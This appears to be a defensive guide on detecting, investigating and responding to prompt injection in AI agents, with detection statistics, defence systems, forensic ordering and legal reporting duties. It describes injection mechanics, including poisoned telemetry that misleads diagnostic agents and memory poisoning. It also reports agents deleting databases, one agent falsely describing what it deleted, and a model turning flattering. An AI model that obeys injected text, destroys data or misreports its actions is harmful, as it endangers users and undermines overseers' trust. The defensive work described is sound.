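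Even a classifier that performs well in tests can produce mostly false alerts, because injections are rare. Suppose 10 of a company's 100,000 daily sessions contain an injection, and its classifier catches 95% of injections but wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions. It would flag 9 or 10 injected sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts would be real. At five minutes per alert, checking them would take about 84 hours of work a day.

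The company then decides to investigate a flagged session only if the agent also took an outward action, such as sending an email. In this example, 2% of harmless sessions and 90% of injected ones include such an action.

| Sessions that remain | Injected | Harmless | Share that are injected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10 | 99,990 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 9.5 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
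| Flagged, with an outward action | 8.6 | about 20 | 30% |

The team now gets about 29 alerts a day, which take less than two and a half hours to check, but it misses about one more injection a day than before.

This calculation assumes that the two signals are independent, meaning that a harmless session is no more likely to include an outward action if the classifier has flagged it. That may not be true, because an email that asks for something is more likely both to resemble an injection and to get an answer from the agent. If 20% of the falsely flagged sessions included an outward action, about 200 false alerts would remain and only 4% of alerts would be real.

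Data from a browser agent in public use also suggest that most flags are false. To build their benchmark, Chen and colleagues collected pages that the agent's classifier had flagged, along with a sample of pages that matched suspicious phrases. After removing duplicates, they had about 1.09 million pages. Three language models judged each page twice, and only 5.3% received the four votes out of six needed to count as an injection. Even if the classifier had flagged all of the pages that counted as injections, only about a tenth of its flags would have been correct.

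### Actions that follow outside text

Behavioural signals don't depend on the wording of an injection. A simple rule flags any session in which the agent reads outside text and then sends, deletes or buys something.

This rule would be useless for the accounts assistant, which answers suppliers' emails all day. The company would need a narrower rule, such as flagging any email that has an internal record attached and is addressed to someone the company has never written to before. It could also compare the order of actions in each session with the usual order. For example, an email agent that forwards a message and then deletes it may be removing the evidence of an attack.

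Behavioural rules miss attacks that only change what the agent tells the user, and these are often the easiest to carry out. In the adaptive tests by Chen and colleagues, attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded 81% of the time when the goal was to change the agent's answer, but 29% when the agent had to change something else, such as a file. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 41% and 8%. Behavioural rules can also miss an injection that acts through the agent's memory in a later session.

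An agent that completes the user's task may still have followed an injection. In the tests with BrowseSafe-Guard, 194 attacks made the agent change something, and in 182 of these it also completed the user's task.

### Provenance checks on tool calls

Provenance checks trace each argument in a tool call back to its source, so like behavioural signals they don't depend on an injection's wording. The two systems below are designed to stop a suspicious call before it runs, but a security team could apply similar checks to stored sessions if the logs are detailed enough.

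#### Agent-Sentry

Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, describe a system that learns what an agent normally does and checks each new action against it:

1. The model states the source of every argument, and whether it copied, derived or made up the value. Agent-Sentry removes these notes before the tool runs.
2. A classifier examines the order of the tool calls and the sources of their arguments, without interpreting the outside text. It allows the call, blocks it or marks it as ambiguous.
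3. If the call is ambiguous, Agent-Sentry looks up values such as recipients and account numbers in a list from earlier harmless sessions. It allows the call if the values are known and come from trusted sources.
4. A language model compares any remaining call with the user's request and makes the final decision. It sees only short excerpts of the outside text, marked as data.

The classifier in step 2 has two versions. One learns from examples, and the other uses rules that combine 11 handwritten checks. With the learned version, only 3.1% of decisions reached the language model.

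The researchers built a test set of 5,380 recorded sessions from seven kinds of agent, including banking, travel and shopping agents. Of these, 2,081 contained a successful injection. They also tested Agent-Sentry on 670 sessions from two existing benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, and 544 of those sessions contained a successful injection.

| Test sessions | Classifier | Injections blocked | Harmless sessions blocked |
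|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own set | Learned | 96.8% | 3.6% |
| Researchers' own set | Rules | 95.3% | 10.7% |
| Existing benchmarks, after training on the researchers' set | Learned | 90.9% | 35.6% |
| Existing benchmarks, after training on the researchers' set | Rules | 95.0% | 20.9% |
| Existing benchmarks, with rules fitted to the same sessions | Rules | 94.3% | 4.9% |

The abstract gives the results in the last row, but the researchers fitted the rules to the same sessions they used for testing, so these results don't show how Agent-Sentry would perform on new sessions. They did this to match the advance knowledge that two competing systems get from their policies. The third and fourth rows are a better guide for a company whose users behave differently from those in the training data.

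False positives increased on the existing benchmarks partly because the users in them leave important details to the agent. If a user asks an agent to read a file and pay the bill in it, the account number has to come from the file, as it would in an attack. The clerk's request to work through the morning's messages leaves just as much to the agent, so false positives could also be a problem for the accounts assistant.

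Agent-Sentry blocked 90.8% to 92.3% of attacks in each of three styles of wording. This supports the idea that provenance matters more than phrasing, but the attackers in this test did not tailor their attacks to Agent-Sentry. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that a fake invoice containing the attacker's account number could get through if it looked like a real one. Agent-Sentry also does not address attacks that affect only the agent's answer.

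Another weakness is that the model reports its own sources, and Yun and colleagues found that such reports can be incomplete. Agent-Sentry checks whether a value appears in the source the model names and searches the outside text for it, but these checks can't catch every error.

#### AgentArmor

AgentArmor, which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance describe in a paper of the same name, uses a separate language model to work out the sources:

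1. It turns the session record into a graph that connects prompts, tool calls, arguments and results. The separate model infers which earlier text led to each choice of tool and each argument.
2. A registry adds information that the session record lacks, such as which files a tool creates. It also rates how confidential and how trustworthy each piece of data is.
3. AgentArmor passes these ratings along the graph. A value with several sources gets the highest confidentiality rating and the lowest trust rating among them.
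4. Before a tool runs, AgentArmor checks whether confidential data would reach a less protected place, or untrusted text would influence something that requires trusted input. If so, it stops the agent.

The supplier list would fail the confidentiality check if the registry rated it as confidential and the stranger's address as unprotected.

The researchers tested AgentArmor on AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks, with nine styles of attack.

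| Model running the agent | Successful attacks detected | False-positive rate | Attack success without and with AgentArmor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 2% | 28% and 4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85% | 8% | 17% and 3% |

AgentArmor's detection rate varied with the style of attack. When the injection was a plain command, it caught only 40% of successful attacks on GPT-4o and 30% on GPT-4o mini. The researchers explain that in these cases the user had told the agent to follow the instructions in a document, so AgentArmor treated the document as trusted. A stricter setting catches more of these attacks but also blocks more legitimate work.

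AgentArmor is also slow. A run took about 21 seconds, and AgentArmor's own analysis accounted for three quarters of that. The separate model has to read the outside text to identify sources, so an injection might mislead it too.

Even a 2% false-positive rate would produce about 2,000 false alerts a day across the company's 100,000 daily sessions. Provenance checks therefore also work better when combined with another signal.

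### Network traffic and decoys

Network monitoring can reveal a leak that is missing from the agent's log. When an application loads an image from an address that contains private data, the request crosses the network even if the agent made no tool call. A new destination or an unusually large transfer is worth checking.

Such leaks are harder to notice when they go through approved services. EchoLeak's request went through a Microsoft service the application already trusted, so a list of unfamiliar destinations might not have included it. Volume is a weak signal when the stolen data is small. In the invented log, the attachment with the supplier list is 212 KB, about the size of an ordinary invoice. Network monitoring also tends to miss damage inside the company, such as a deleted database, because no data has to leave the network.

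A decoy is a fake password, access token or record. The company sets an alert for any attempt to use it. Decoys should produce few false alarms, because no legitimate task needs them.

The accounts department could add an invented supplier to its list, with an email address that the security team monitors. If a message arrives there, someone has probably obtained the list. This works even if the company has no record of the session in which the list leaked, but only once someone uses the address. The security team also can't tell from the alert whether the leak was caused by an injection, a mistake by the assistant or a dishonest employee.

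Decoys need careful placement. If the clerk asks for a list of all suppliers, the assistant will legitimately read the invented one, so alerting on every read would cause false alarms. An alert when the assistant sends the record outside the company would be more useful.

### Blocked outputs and user reports

A sudden rise in blocked tool calls may mean someone is trying different attacks. Automated attackers often fail several times before they succeed. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the attackers needed an average of about 10 attempts per task without BrowseSafe-Guard and 17 with it, counting each unsuccessful search as 64 attempts. If those attempts reach the company's own agent, its output checks may reject some of them and give the team time to respond.

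An attacker who practises on a private copy of the same product leaves no trail of blocked calls. A rise in blocked calls can also have an innocent cause, such as a new rule that blocks legitimate work. The team should compare blocked calls by sender, document and rule. Twenty blocked calls after emails from one unknown sender are more suspicious than twenty spread across the company on the day of an update.

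Refusals by the model are a weaker signal. When Chen and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5.1 to classify web pages, it refused for 42% of the injected pages and 18% of the clean ones. Since injections are rare, most refusals would come from clean pages.

User reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to monitor. A user discovered that Replit's agent had deleted a database, and a developer noticed the instructions in Alibaba Cloud's error messages. But users see only the results. If the assistant answers every email correctly but also sends the supplier list to a stranger, the clerk may have no reason to complain. Users may also report an injection as an ordinary bug, so support staff need to know which complaints to pass to the security team, such as complaints about an answer recommending an unexpected link or a sent message the user doesn't remember requesting.

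### When telemetry misleads the agent reading it

Some companies use AI agents to read telemetry, find the cause of a fault and suggest or carry out a repair. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, showed that outsiders can mislead these agents without access to the company's internal systems. Software often logs part of a visitor's request when an error occurs, so a visitor can add text to the logs by causing an error. In the study, text containing a believable but false explanation of a fault led agents to choose harmful repairs.

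The injected text can mislead the agent with false evidence while the agent still tries to fix the fault. Because the text doesn't have to tell the agent to abandon its task, detectors trained to find conventional injections may miss it. The researchers' attacks evaded products from Microsoft and Meta.

A company that uses an AI agent to review alerts about its accounts assistant faces the same risk. The reviewing agent may read the suspicious email along with the log, and the email could cause it to dismiss the alert. A person should check the original records before closing a serious alert, and the reviewing agent should not be able to delete evidence or change systems.

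Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield, that cleans telemetry before the agent reads it. It relies on telemetry's regular structure and on the fact that diagnosing a fault rarely requires text from users. In their tests, it blocked the attacks without making the agent worse at its job. It is less suitable for investigating prompt injection, where the outsider's text may be the main evidence.

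## What should a response team do first, and whom must it tell?

Suppose the accounts department planted an invented supplier in its supplier list, and a message arrives for that supplier. The security team opens the assistant's log and finds that in session 418 the assistant emailed the list to address-X. The team can start responding before it knows why this happened. It must confirm the harm, preserve evidence, contain the incident, find other affected sessions, remove the cause, restore normal work and notify everyone who needs to know. These steps overlap, and a legal deadline may be running while the team is still collecting evidence.

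### Confirming the harm

The team should first check the affected systems directly, because the agent's account may be wrong. Replit's agent, for example, gave a false account of the database it had deleted. For the supplier list, the mail gateway's record shows that the message was delivered, and the stored attachment shows which details left the company. After a deletion, the team would query the database and check the backups. After a payment, it would check the bank's records.

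In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) recommend quickly reviewing a suspected incident to verify that it has occurred, then estimating its severity and urgency. They advise against handling incidents in order of arrival. Their report is the third revision of SP 800-61, a widely used incident response guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

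To estimate severity using OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025), the team scores the incident from 1 to 4 in several areas, such as data, availability and reputation, and uses the highest score as the overall severity. The leaked list could therefore count as critical even though the assistant still works normally. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) adds that severity should reflect what the agent could have reached as well as what it did. An assistant that has sent one email needs faster attention if it can also make payments.

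The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man tells teams to classify the incident first, for instance as data exposure, prompt injection, tool abuse or an output-handling exploit. At this stage the team can be sure only that session 418 is a data exposure, but the guidance allows more than one category, so the team can add another later.

### Stopping the agent without losing evidence

A running agent may do more damage, but stopping it can destroy evidence. When the program ends, its working memory is lost, along with any context the scaffolding has not saved.

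Published advice differs on what to do first. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends making forensic copies before containment. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which covers agents with a hidden compromise, starts with containment. Its first actions include revoking the agent's credentials and blocking its outgoing connections.

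A team can often stop the harm and preserve the evidence, because it can block an agent's actions without ending the program. For example, it could set the mail gateway to hold all messages from the assistant's account, copy the session's context and the scaffolding's memory, and only then shut the assistant down. The team should block all the tools that can cause harm at once, since an agent that gets an error from one tool may try another.

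If an agent is deleting records, the team should stop it immediately, even if that means losing evidence it has no time to copy. That may still be too late. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database and backups took nine seconds, while OWASP's example target for a critical incident is to begin containment within 15 minutes. That target can limit continuing harm, such as a series of leaked emails, but stopping faster harm requires an automatic block, which Nelson and colleagues suggest considering alongside manual containment.

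Some teams leave an attacker active to learn more about the attack. Nelson and colleagues warn that the attacker may use the delay to gain further access, and advise discussing the plan with the legal department first. When an AI agent is involved, the team can usually study the attack more safely by running a copy of the agent in an isolated environment with fake data.

### Which evidence disappears first

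Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose an order of volatility for AI systems, which ranks evidence by how quickly it disappears. They adapted it from RFC 3227, older guidance under which investigators start with a computer's memory and collect disks and archives later. The right-hand column applies their ranking to a company that runs its own agent on another company's model.

| Evidence, most volatile first | What it contains | Can the company save it? |
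|---|---|---|
| 1. Accelerator memory | The model's intermediate calculations, on the chips that run it | No, the chips belong to the provider |
| 2. Assembled context | Everything the model received at one step | Only if the scaffolding saved it |
| 3. Traffic in transit | Requests and tool calls crossing the network | Only if a capture was already running |
| 4. Host memory | The current state of the scaffolding | Yes, if the company runs the server and copies it before shutdown |
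| 5. Serving logs | Requests, responses and routing decisions | Its own logs, but not the provider's |
| 6. Retrieval store | Documents the agent searches, and their index | Yes, as a snapshot |
| 7. Tool-call records and agent memory | Past actions and saved notes | Yes, if the scaffolding keeps them |
| 8. Model weights | The trained model | No |
| 9. Training data and history | How the developer made the model | No |

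Evidence near the top of the table often exists only if the company was already recording it, and the provider holds the evidence at the bottom. The company can realistically save the evidence in rows 4 to 7, plus whatever it recorded from rows 2 and 3. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise collecting the most volatile evidence within reach first, even if more durable evidence would be more informative.

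They have not yet tested their approach on a set of real investigations, and a team may have reason to change the order. For example, they rank agent memory as more stable than the retrieval store, but an agent that stays in use could rewrite its memory in the next session.

Host memory is also of limited use, because ordinary forensic tools can copy it but do not yet interpret the data structures of agent software well. A saved context is much easier to read, so a company with a limited budget should improve its logging before buying memory-analysis tools.

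For session 418, the team would copy the log, the supplier's email and the assistant's notes, then the system prompt, tool descriptions and rules in force at the time. It would also record the model's version. It should hash each copy and save any web pages the assistant read.

Nelson and colleagues recommend that teams record each action they take, even in incidents that don't need the formal evidence handling used in prosecutions. They also recommend restricting access to these records, which may contain personal data or details of an unfixed flaw.

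The provider may hold records that the company lacks. The team should ask for them on the first day, before the provider deletes its logs or changes the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that these requests have no standard procedure, so the company depends on the provider's cooperation or on its contract.

### Choosing what to shut off

Shutting down the whole agent is the simplest way to contain an incident, but it also stops legitimate work. The team can choose a narrower measure if it understands the incident well enough.

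| What the team shuts off | Effect on the accounts assistant | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| One session | Session 418 ends | Other sessions that read the same email or saved note |
| One tool | The assistant can read mail but not send it | Leaks through other tools, such as web access |
| One connector | The assistant loses its link to the invoice database | Misuse of data already in its context or memory |
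| One credential | Nothing can use that password or token | Access through other credentials |
| The whole agent | All its work stops | Misuse of stolen data or credentials by the attacker |

A connector is the link between an agent and an outside system. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend that a company be able to revoke an agent's access to one connector within minutes, without reinstalling the application. The company has to build and test this control before an incident.

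If the team does not know where the injection is, it needs broader measures. Ending session 418 would achieve little if the instruction had reached the assistant's memory. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also recommends making shared storage read-only and turning off automatic forwarding and synchronisation. These steps limit the spread even if the source is unknown.

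For the accounts assistant, the team could reasonably start by disabling outgoing mail and memory writes and quarantining the suspect email. The assistant could still look up invoices while clerks send replies themselves. If the team then finds that the assistant has read a password, the team must also revoke it.

The Coalition for Secure AI matches containment to the type of system. It suggests resetting an agent's memory, quarantining the sources of a system that retrieves documents, and disabling the tools of an agent that can act. Some of these measures destroy evidence, which is one reason it advises making copies first. It also suggests lowering a basic model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. This may make the output more consistent, but the model could then follow an injection consistently.

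### Checking that revocation worked

A team can wrongly believe it has revoked a credential. Cline's staff deleted the wrong npm token and did not notice because the management page they checked did not display the exposed token.

The reliable way to check that an old credential no longer works is to make a harmless request with it and confirm that the service refuses. If nobody has a copy of the credential, the team can compare its fingerprint, a short identifying code, with that of the one it revoked. Cline now requires checks of this kind.

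The test should cover every service that accepts the credential. A service may keep login sessions open after a password change, so the team may have to end them separately.

### Finding other affected sessions

Nelson and colleagues advise checking other possible targets, as well as the known ones, for signs of the incident. The sender of the suspect email may have written to other departments, and the assistant may have read the same message in several sessions. If the team skips this check, the incident may continue elsewhere unnoticed.

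The team can begin by searching stored emails for the same sender or text as in session 418, the gateway's records for address-X, and the assistant's memory for notes from that session. An attacker can change the wording and the recipient for each target, so the team should also search for similar actions, such as other emails that carried internal lists to new addresses.

The search should start from when the agent could first have read the injected text, which may be long before the alert. Cline's search went back to the launch of the vulnerable job. The company traced each version of its editor extension to an authorised build. It also downloaded every npm package from the period and compared each one file by file with the source code.

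The team should also search sessions after the suspected one, because a search limited to sessions that read the original email could miss the harm. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources and identified 284 distinct attacks on agents. Of the 34 that poison an agent's memory or the documents it retrieves, 31 take effect only when the agent later recalls or retrieves the poisoned content. These figures describe published attacks, many of them experiments, so they don't show how often this happens in practice.

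Meghnagi and colleagues recommend asking what the agent could reach in each affected session. This includes the documents it could retrieve, the tools it could use and the other systems that relied on its output. For example, if the accounts assistant was affected and the sales department's agent reads its summaries, the team has to check the sales agent as well.

### Removing injected content

Injected text is stored outside the model, so replacing the model does not remove it. The text may be in documents, memory entries or tool descriptions, and each needs a different kind of clean-up. The team also has to replace any credentials the agent may have exposed.

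The team should move the suspect email out of the assistant's reach and keep a protected copy as evidence. If the assistant searches an index of past emails, deleting the original may leave its text in the index. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore recommends rebuilding the index after removing the poisoned data. The team also has to look for forwarded copies and saved summaries of it.

Memory entries are harder to clean because one false note can lead to others. The assistant might copy a false address for payment queries into a later summary of supplier contacts. If every entry has a recorded source, the team can trace which notes came from the false one and delete only those affected. Otherwise, the team may have to restore the memory to its state before the first exposure, which also removes legitimate notes made since then.

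The team should compare each tool description with the version the company approved. Truong-Le and colleagues describe attacks in which a tool behaves normally during inspection and changes after deployment. Reinstalling the latest version could bring the problem back, so the team needs a known safe version and a way to block unapproved changes. For coding agents, the team should also check project instructions and settings files against their approved versions.

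The team should replace every credential that the agent could have revealed, even if nobody appears to have used it. A password may have appeared in a tool result and then in the agent's log, so the team should also check who can read that log.

Published research offers little help with this work. Truong-Le and colleagues counted 452 safeguards in their sources. Of these, 247 are meant to prevent attacks, 14 repair what an attack has changed, and two support recovery afterwards. The exact number of each type is uncertain, because two people who classified safeguards independently agreed on the type in 69% of the cases they could compare. The gap is still large enough to suggest that researchers have neglected clean-up.

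### Restoring data and access

*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) points out that resetting a conversation does not undo what the agent has done in other systems. The team has to go through the recorded tool calls and decide how to reverse each harmful one. It can restore a deleted record from a backup, but it cannot take back the supplier list, so warning suppliers about fraudulent payment requests may be the best it can do.

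The response team should check backups before using them, because they may contain the same injected text or damaged data. The company should also protect backups from the agent, for example by keeping one copy offline or under a separate administrator's control.

The team should restore the agent's permissions in stages. The accounts assistant could start by reading mail and looking up invoices, then draft replies for clerks to approve, and finally send routine replies to known suppliers. At each stage, the team would watch the assistant's tool calls more closely than usual.

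A change meant to stop one injection can affect other work. For example, new wording in the system prompt might make the assistant refuse ordinary requests for invoices. Meghnagi and colleagues therefore recommend rerunning a standard set of attacks and normal tasks after every change. Because models respond inconsistently, the team should repeat these tests several times in an isolated environment. It should also confirm separately that the output check blocks the harmful tool call whenever the model produces it.

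*AIR* (2026) describes a research framework that builds detection, containment, recovery and clean-up into the agent's working loop. This could make the response much faster. People would still have to handle anything the agent cannot detect or control, such as a stolen credential that an attacker is using elsewhere.

### How published guidance differs

The main guides recommend the same broad sequence: preparing records in advance, preserving evidence, containing the incident, removing its cause, and testing the system before returning it to normal use. They differ in how much guidance they give on agents.

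| Guidance | Most useful for | Limitation in an agent incident |
|---|---|---|
| Nelson and colleagues (NIST) | Setting priorities, weighing trade-offs and finding other targets | Deliberately omits step-by-step procedures |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Containment by type of system, and clean-up of memory and documents | Its response to injected web content does not stop the agent |
| OWASP | Severity scores, staff roles and target times | Much of its clean-up advice concerns model files and training data |
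| Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man | Sorting reports by type and asking quick questions about severity | Starts with the type of incident, which may not be clear yet |

NIST's previous revision, from 2012, was a guide to handling incidents. Nelson and colleagues left its procedures out of the new revision because procedures change too often and vary too much between organisations. A company that adopts only the new revision therefore has to write its own steps for agents.

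The Coalition for Secure AI builds on NIST's revision and adds sample playbooks. In its playbook for prompt injection, the response depends on how the injected text arrived. If a user typed it, the response is to suspend the session, and if it was in an agent's configuration, the response is to shut down the agent. If it was in web content, the only step before alerting the security team is to filter or re-rank the retrieved documents. This may protect the next answer, but it does not address a tool call the agent has already made.

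OWASP's July 2025 guide discusses how to contain an incident in which the AI system itself is the source of harmful actions, but gives few details specific to agents. Its advice to verify model files and clean training data suits a company that trains its own models. The Coalition's advice on memory and documents would be more useful to a company whose agent read a malicious email.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also has a playbook for AI incidents, which focuses on cooperation between government and industry. The Isle of Man's guidance is closer to a checklist for the first hour, with questions about whether the assistant shared sensitive data or changed records, whether the incident is continuing, and whether the agent has broad permissions. It also treats output-handling exploits as a separate type of incident, which may prompt a team to look for a missing output check as well as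 an injection.

A company also has to decide in advance who can shut the agent down. In the Coalition's example, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, engineers carry out the decision, and the legal team advises. Meghnagi and colleagues count at least four groups with a stake in an AI incident: the security team, the AI platform team, the application's owner, and the privacy or legal office. If these groups have not agreed on their roles, each may wait for another to act.

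### Reporting to authorities and affected people

Most reporting duties depend on the harm, so a company may have to report before it knows whether an injection was the cause. The same data-breach duty can apply whether an assistant sent personal data to the wrong person by mistake or on an attacker's instructions.

These are the first deadlines under the main EU laws:

| Law | What triggers a report | First deadline |
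|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after the company learns of it |
| NIS2, for essential and important services | A significant incident | An early warning within 24 hours |
| DORA, for financial firms | A major technology incident | 4 hours after the firm classifies it as major, and at most 24 hours after it learns of it |
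| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | Normally 15 days after the provider learns of it |

The supplier list contains personal data if it names contacts or gives the bank details of people who trade under their own names. The company would then have to assess the risk quickly and might have to notify the data-protection authority. If the risk to those people is high, the GDPR also requires the company to tell them without undue delay.

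In the United States, notification duties depend on the industry and the state. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that all 50 states have their own breach-notification laws and separate federal laws cover health information and critical infrastructure. It recommends getting legal advice because one incident can fall under several of these laws. Contracts may add shorter deadlines for telling customers or suppliers.

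#### The AI Act's reporting rules

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days, or sooner in the gravest cases. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Before informing the authorities, the provider may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause. This could conflict with a quick clean-up, so the team should involve its lawyers before changing a high-risk system.

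Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must inform the provider and the relevant authorities if it identifies a serious incident. If it cannot reach the provider, the duties in Article 73 apply to the organisation instead.

These rules have little practical effect in December 2026. The Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 26, apply from December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Article 73 depends on the same high-risk category. Meghnagi and colleagues call 2026 the year AI incidents become a regulatory reality, which is true of existing data-protection and security laws but premature for the Act's high-risk rules.

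Even after those dates, Articles 26 and 73 would probably not cover the accounts assistant, because handling invoices is not in itself a high-risk use.

### Telling the vendor and the public

If the incident reveals a flaw in a vendor's product, the company should tell the vendor privately. In coordinated disclosure, the vendor gets time to fix the flaw before the details become public. The report should include the product's version, the settings and the evidence, but no customer data that the vendor doesn't need.

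A flaw in a product may also receive a CVE number, as EchoLeak did even though customers had nothing to install. A single malicious email would not receive one, nor would the accounts department's failure to write a rule for its own assistant. If the assistant's software ignored a correctly written rule, the vendor should consider a CVE.

Reporting a problem to a vendor helps only if someone there reads the report. After failing to act on Khan's private report, Cline began setting response times and monitoring its security mailbox and private reports on GitHub. A company that gets no reply from a vendor can ask a national cybersecurity agency to help with the disclosure.

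The company may also share its findings with other organisations, for example through an industry group or the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases. It should remove personal data first and describe the injection in general terms.

Early notices should separate what the team has confirmed from what it suspects. On the first day, the company can report that its assistant sent a supplier list to an outside address, when it did so, and whose details the list contained. It should describe prompt injection only as a possible cause until investigators have tested that explanation.

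## How do investigators decide whether an injection caused the action?

In session 418, the accounts assistant read an email from outside the company and, 21 seconds later, sent the supplier list to address-X. The order of events is a reason to suspect that the email caused the action, but it does not show that the assistant would have acted differently without the email.

Investigators can apply three tests, starting with the easiest. They check whether the suspect text was in the context before the action, whether the action matches that text better than it matches the user's task, and whether the action stops when they remove only that text. The first two need only the session records. The third needs replays, but it is the only one that tests cause and effect.

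### Rival explanations

Evidence that fits an injection often fits other explanations too, so it helps to list those first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include the null hypothesis that the harm occurred without any attack, because a model that works as designed can still produce a harmful result.

| Explanation | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Injection | Outside text reached the context before the action, and the action matches it in ways that the user's request does not explain |
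| Misread task | The action is a possible reading of the user's request, and the agent also takes it without the outside text |
| Missed hazard | The action serves the task, but a shared database, a similar name or a wrong unit makes it harmful |
| Malicious component | The harm follows the use of one tool or package, or a tool did something that the tool call did not request |
| Stolen credentials | Another system logged an action under the agent's account, but the agent's log has no matching tool call |
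| Changed model | Similar errors begin in many unrelated sessions after an update |
| The agent's own misconduct | The agent pursued a goal outside its task, and no outside text suggested it |

The log of session 418 makes two of these explanations less likely. If a thief had used the assistant's password to send the mail directly, the gateway would show a message with no matching tool call in the log. The log contains the call, so stolen credentials are unlikely unless the thief could also write to the log.

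A tampered mail tool is also unlikely. In one incident that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, a malicious mail server added a hidden recipient to messages, and GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in all 30 repeated sessions just by sending mail through it. In such a case, the extra address would appear in the gateway's record but not in the tool call, whereas the call in session 418 includes address-X. A poisoned tool description is still possible, because the assistant would have read it before writing the call.

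To test whether a change to the model caused the action, the team would look for similar errors in other sessions that used the same version. A developer may not understand the effects of its own update. Ezell and colleagues describe how GPT-4o became overly flattering after an update in April 2025, and OpenAI could only suggest that several changes that had each looked beneficial had combined badly.

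An agent's surroundings can also trigger misconduct. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the first step of the Hugging Face incident with 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, half of which lacked a key they needed to finish their task. Of these 35 agents, 11 posted requests for their key when the configuration listed a shared message board, but none of the 70 agents posted when it listed a read-only mirror instead. Reading the agents' messages alone would not have shown that the posts depended on this one line of configuration.

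An incident can have several causes at once, including all three kinds that Ezell and colleagues describe: the agent's design, its circumstances, and its errors of understanding or decision. For example, an injection may succeed partly because the user's request was vague.

### Was the suspect text in the context before the action?

An email can be in an agent's inbox without entering the model's context. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt twelve published injection exploits, the injected text reached the model in only 108 of 166 logged sessions. In the other 58, the text could not have influenced what the model did.

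The log for session 418 shows that the assistant read the suspect email before it wrote the tool call. If the company saved the assembled context, the team should check that it includes the suspect passage, since the scaffolding may have shortened the email.

Investigators can reasonably start with the most recent outside text the agent read. *AgentSentry* (2026) examined attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark and found that in most runs the injected instruction took effect at, or right after, the first tool result that contained it. But investigators should also check earlier entries in the session record. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) labelled the main cause of 532 unsafe actions by agents. On average, the cause came about three to four entries before the action, depending on the source of the sessions, and the longest gap was 17 entries. In one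 session, an instruction in the agent's saved memory led it to disclose banking records several tool calls later.

This test rules out text that arrived too late to cause the action, but many possible causes may remain. The assistant might have read a dozen emails before it sent the list.

### Does the action match the text?

According to *ActGuard* (2026), arguments that an attacker has manipulated often appear word for word, or nearly so, in earlier tool results. For example, the team might find address-X only in the suspect email, in a passage that asks for the supplier list.

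A matching address is weak evidence, because legitimate tasks, such as paying an invoice, also use details from outside text. *AttriGuard* (2026) draws a more useful distinction. In normal work, the user's request is the main cause of the action and outside text supplies details, whereas in an injection the outside text determines the action itself. The clerk's request to work through the messages could explain a reply to the sender, but not the attachment.

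*AttriGuard* also warns that attackers can easily manipulate judgments about cause that rely on plausibility. An attacker can present the request as part of the clerk's work, so that sending the list looks like a sensible way to finish the task. A simple search for the address would also miss an injection that contains it in encoded form, as in the Morse message that Grok relayed.

### Methods for locating the responsible text

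A long session may contain more text than an investigator can read closely. Researchers have developed several methods for finding the relevant passage. Some methods look for text that resembles an injection, while others look for text that influenced the model.

#### Finding injected text in a document or log

*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, designed partly for investigations, for finding injected text in a document that someone already suspects. The method splits the document where the meaning of neighbouring words changes sharply. A detector trained on fragments then finds the injected instructions, and a further step finds the data that came with them.

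In one test, 30 products each had seven genuine reviews and three that together contained an injection. The method wrongly flagged at most 1% of the genuine reviews and missed 2% to 4% of the injected reviews. A standard detector that checked each review separately missed 69% or 82% of the injected reviews, depending on the attack.

These figures don't measure whether PromptLocate finds causes, because it can flag an injection that didn't change the model's summary. It found nearly all the injected reviews, but the injections changed the summary for only 30% of the products with one attack and 57% with the other.

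*DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) tries to make this distinction using only the session log. It trains a small model to label each step as ordinary, the entry point of an injection, hijacked, or a resisted injection. The model identified the exact entry point in 98.7% of attacked sessions and did not flag any of 218 sessions in which the agent had resisted.

Real logs will probably be harder, because the sessions were synthetic, came from a single generator and had only 3 to 11 steps. The 1,140 naturally occurring failed runs in *LongRCA Bench* (2026) average 156 steps. The identities in the synthetic data also follow a pattern that lets a simple lookup tell attacked sessions from others with 86% accuracy. Pinjari and Saint-Germain acknowledge that their model could pick up the same pattern.

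#### Finding text that influenced the model

When a model writes a token, its attention weights indicate how much it draws on each earlier token. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses these weights to score each passage in the context. It repeats the calculation on random subsets of the passages because several copies of the same instruction can split the model's attention.

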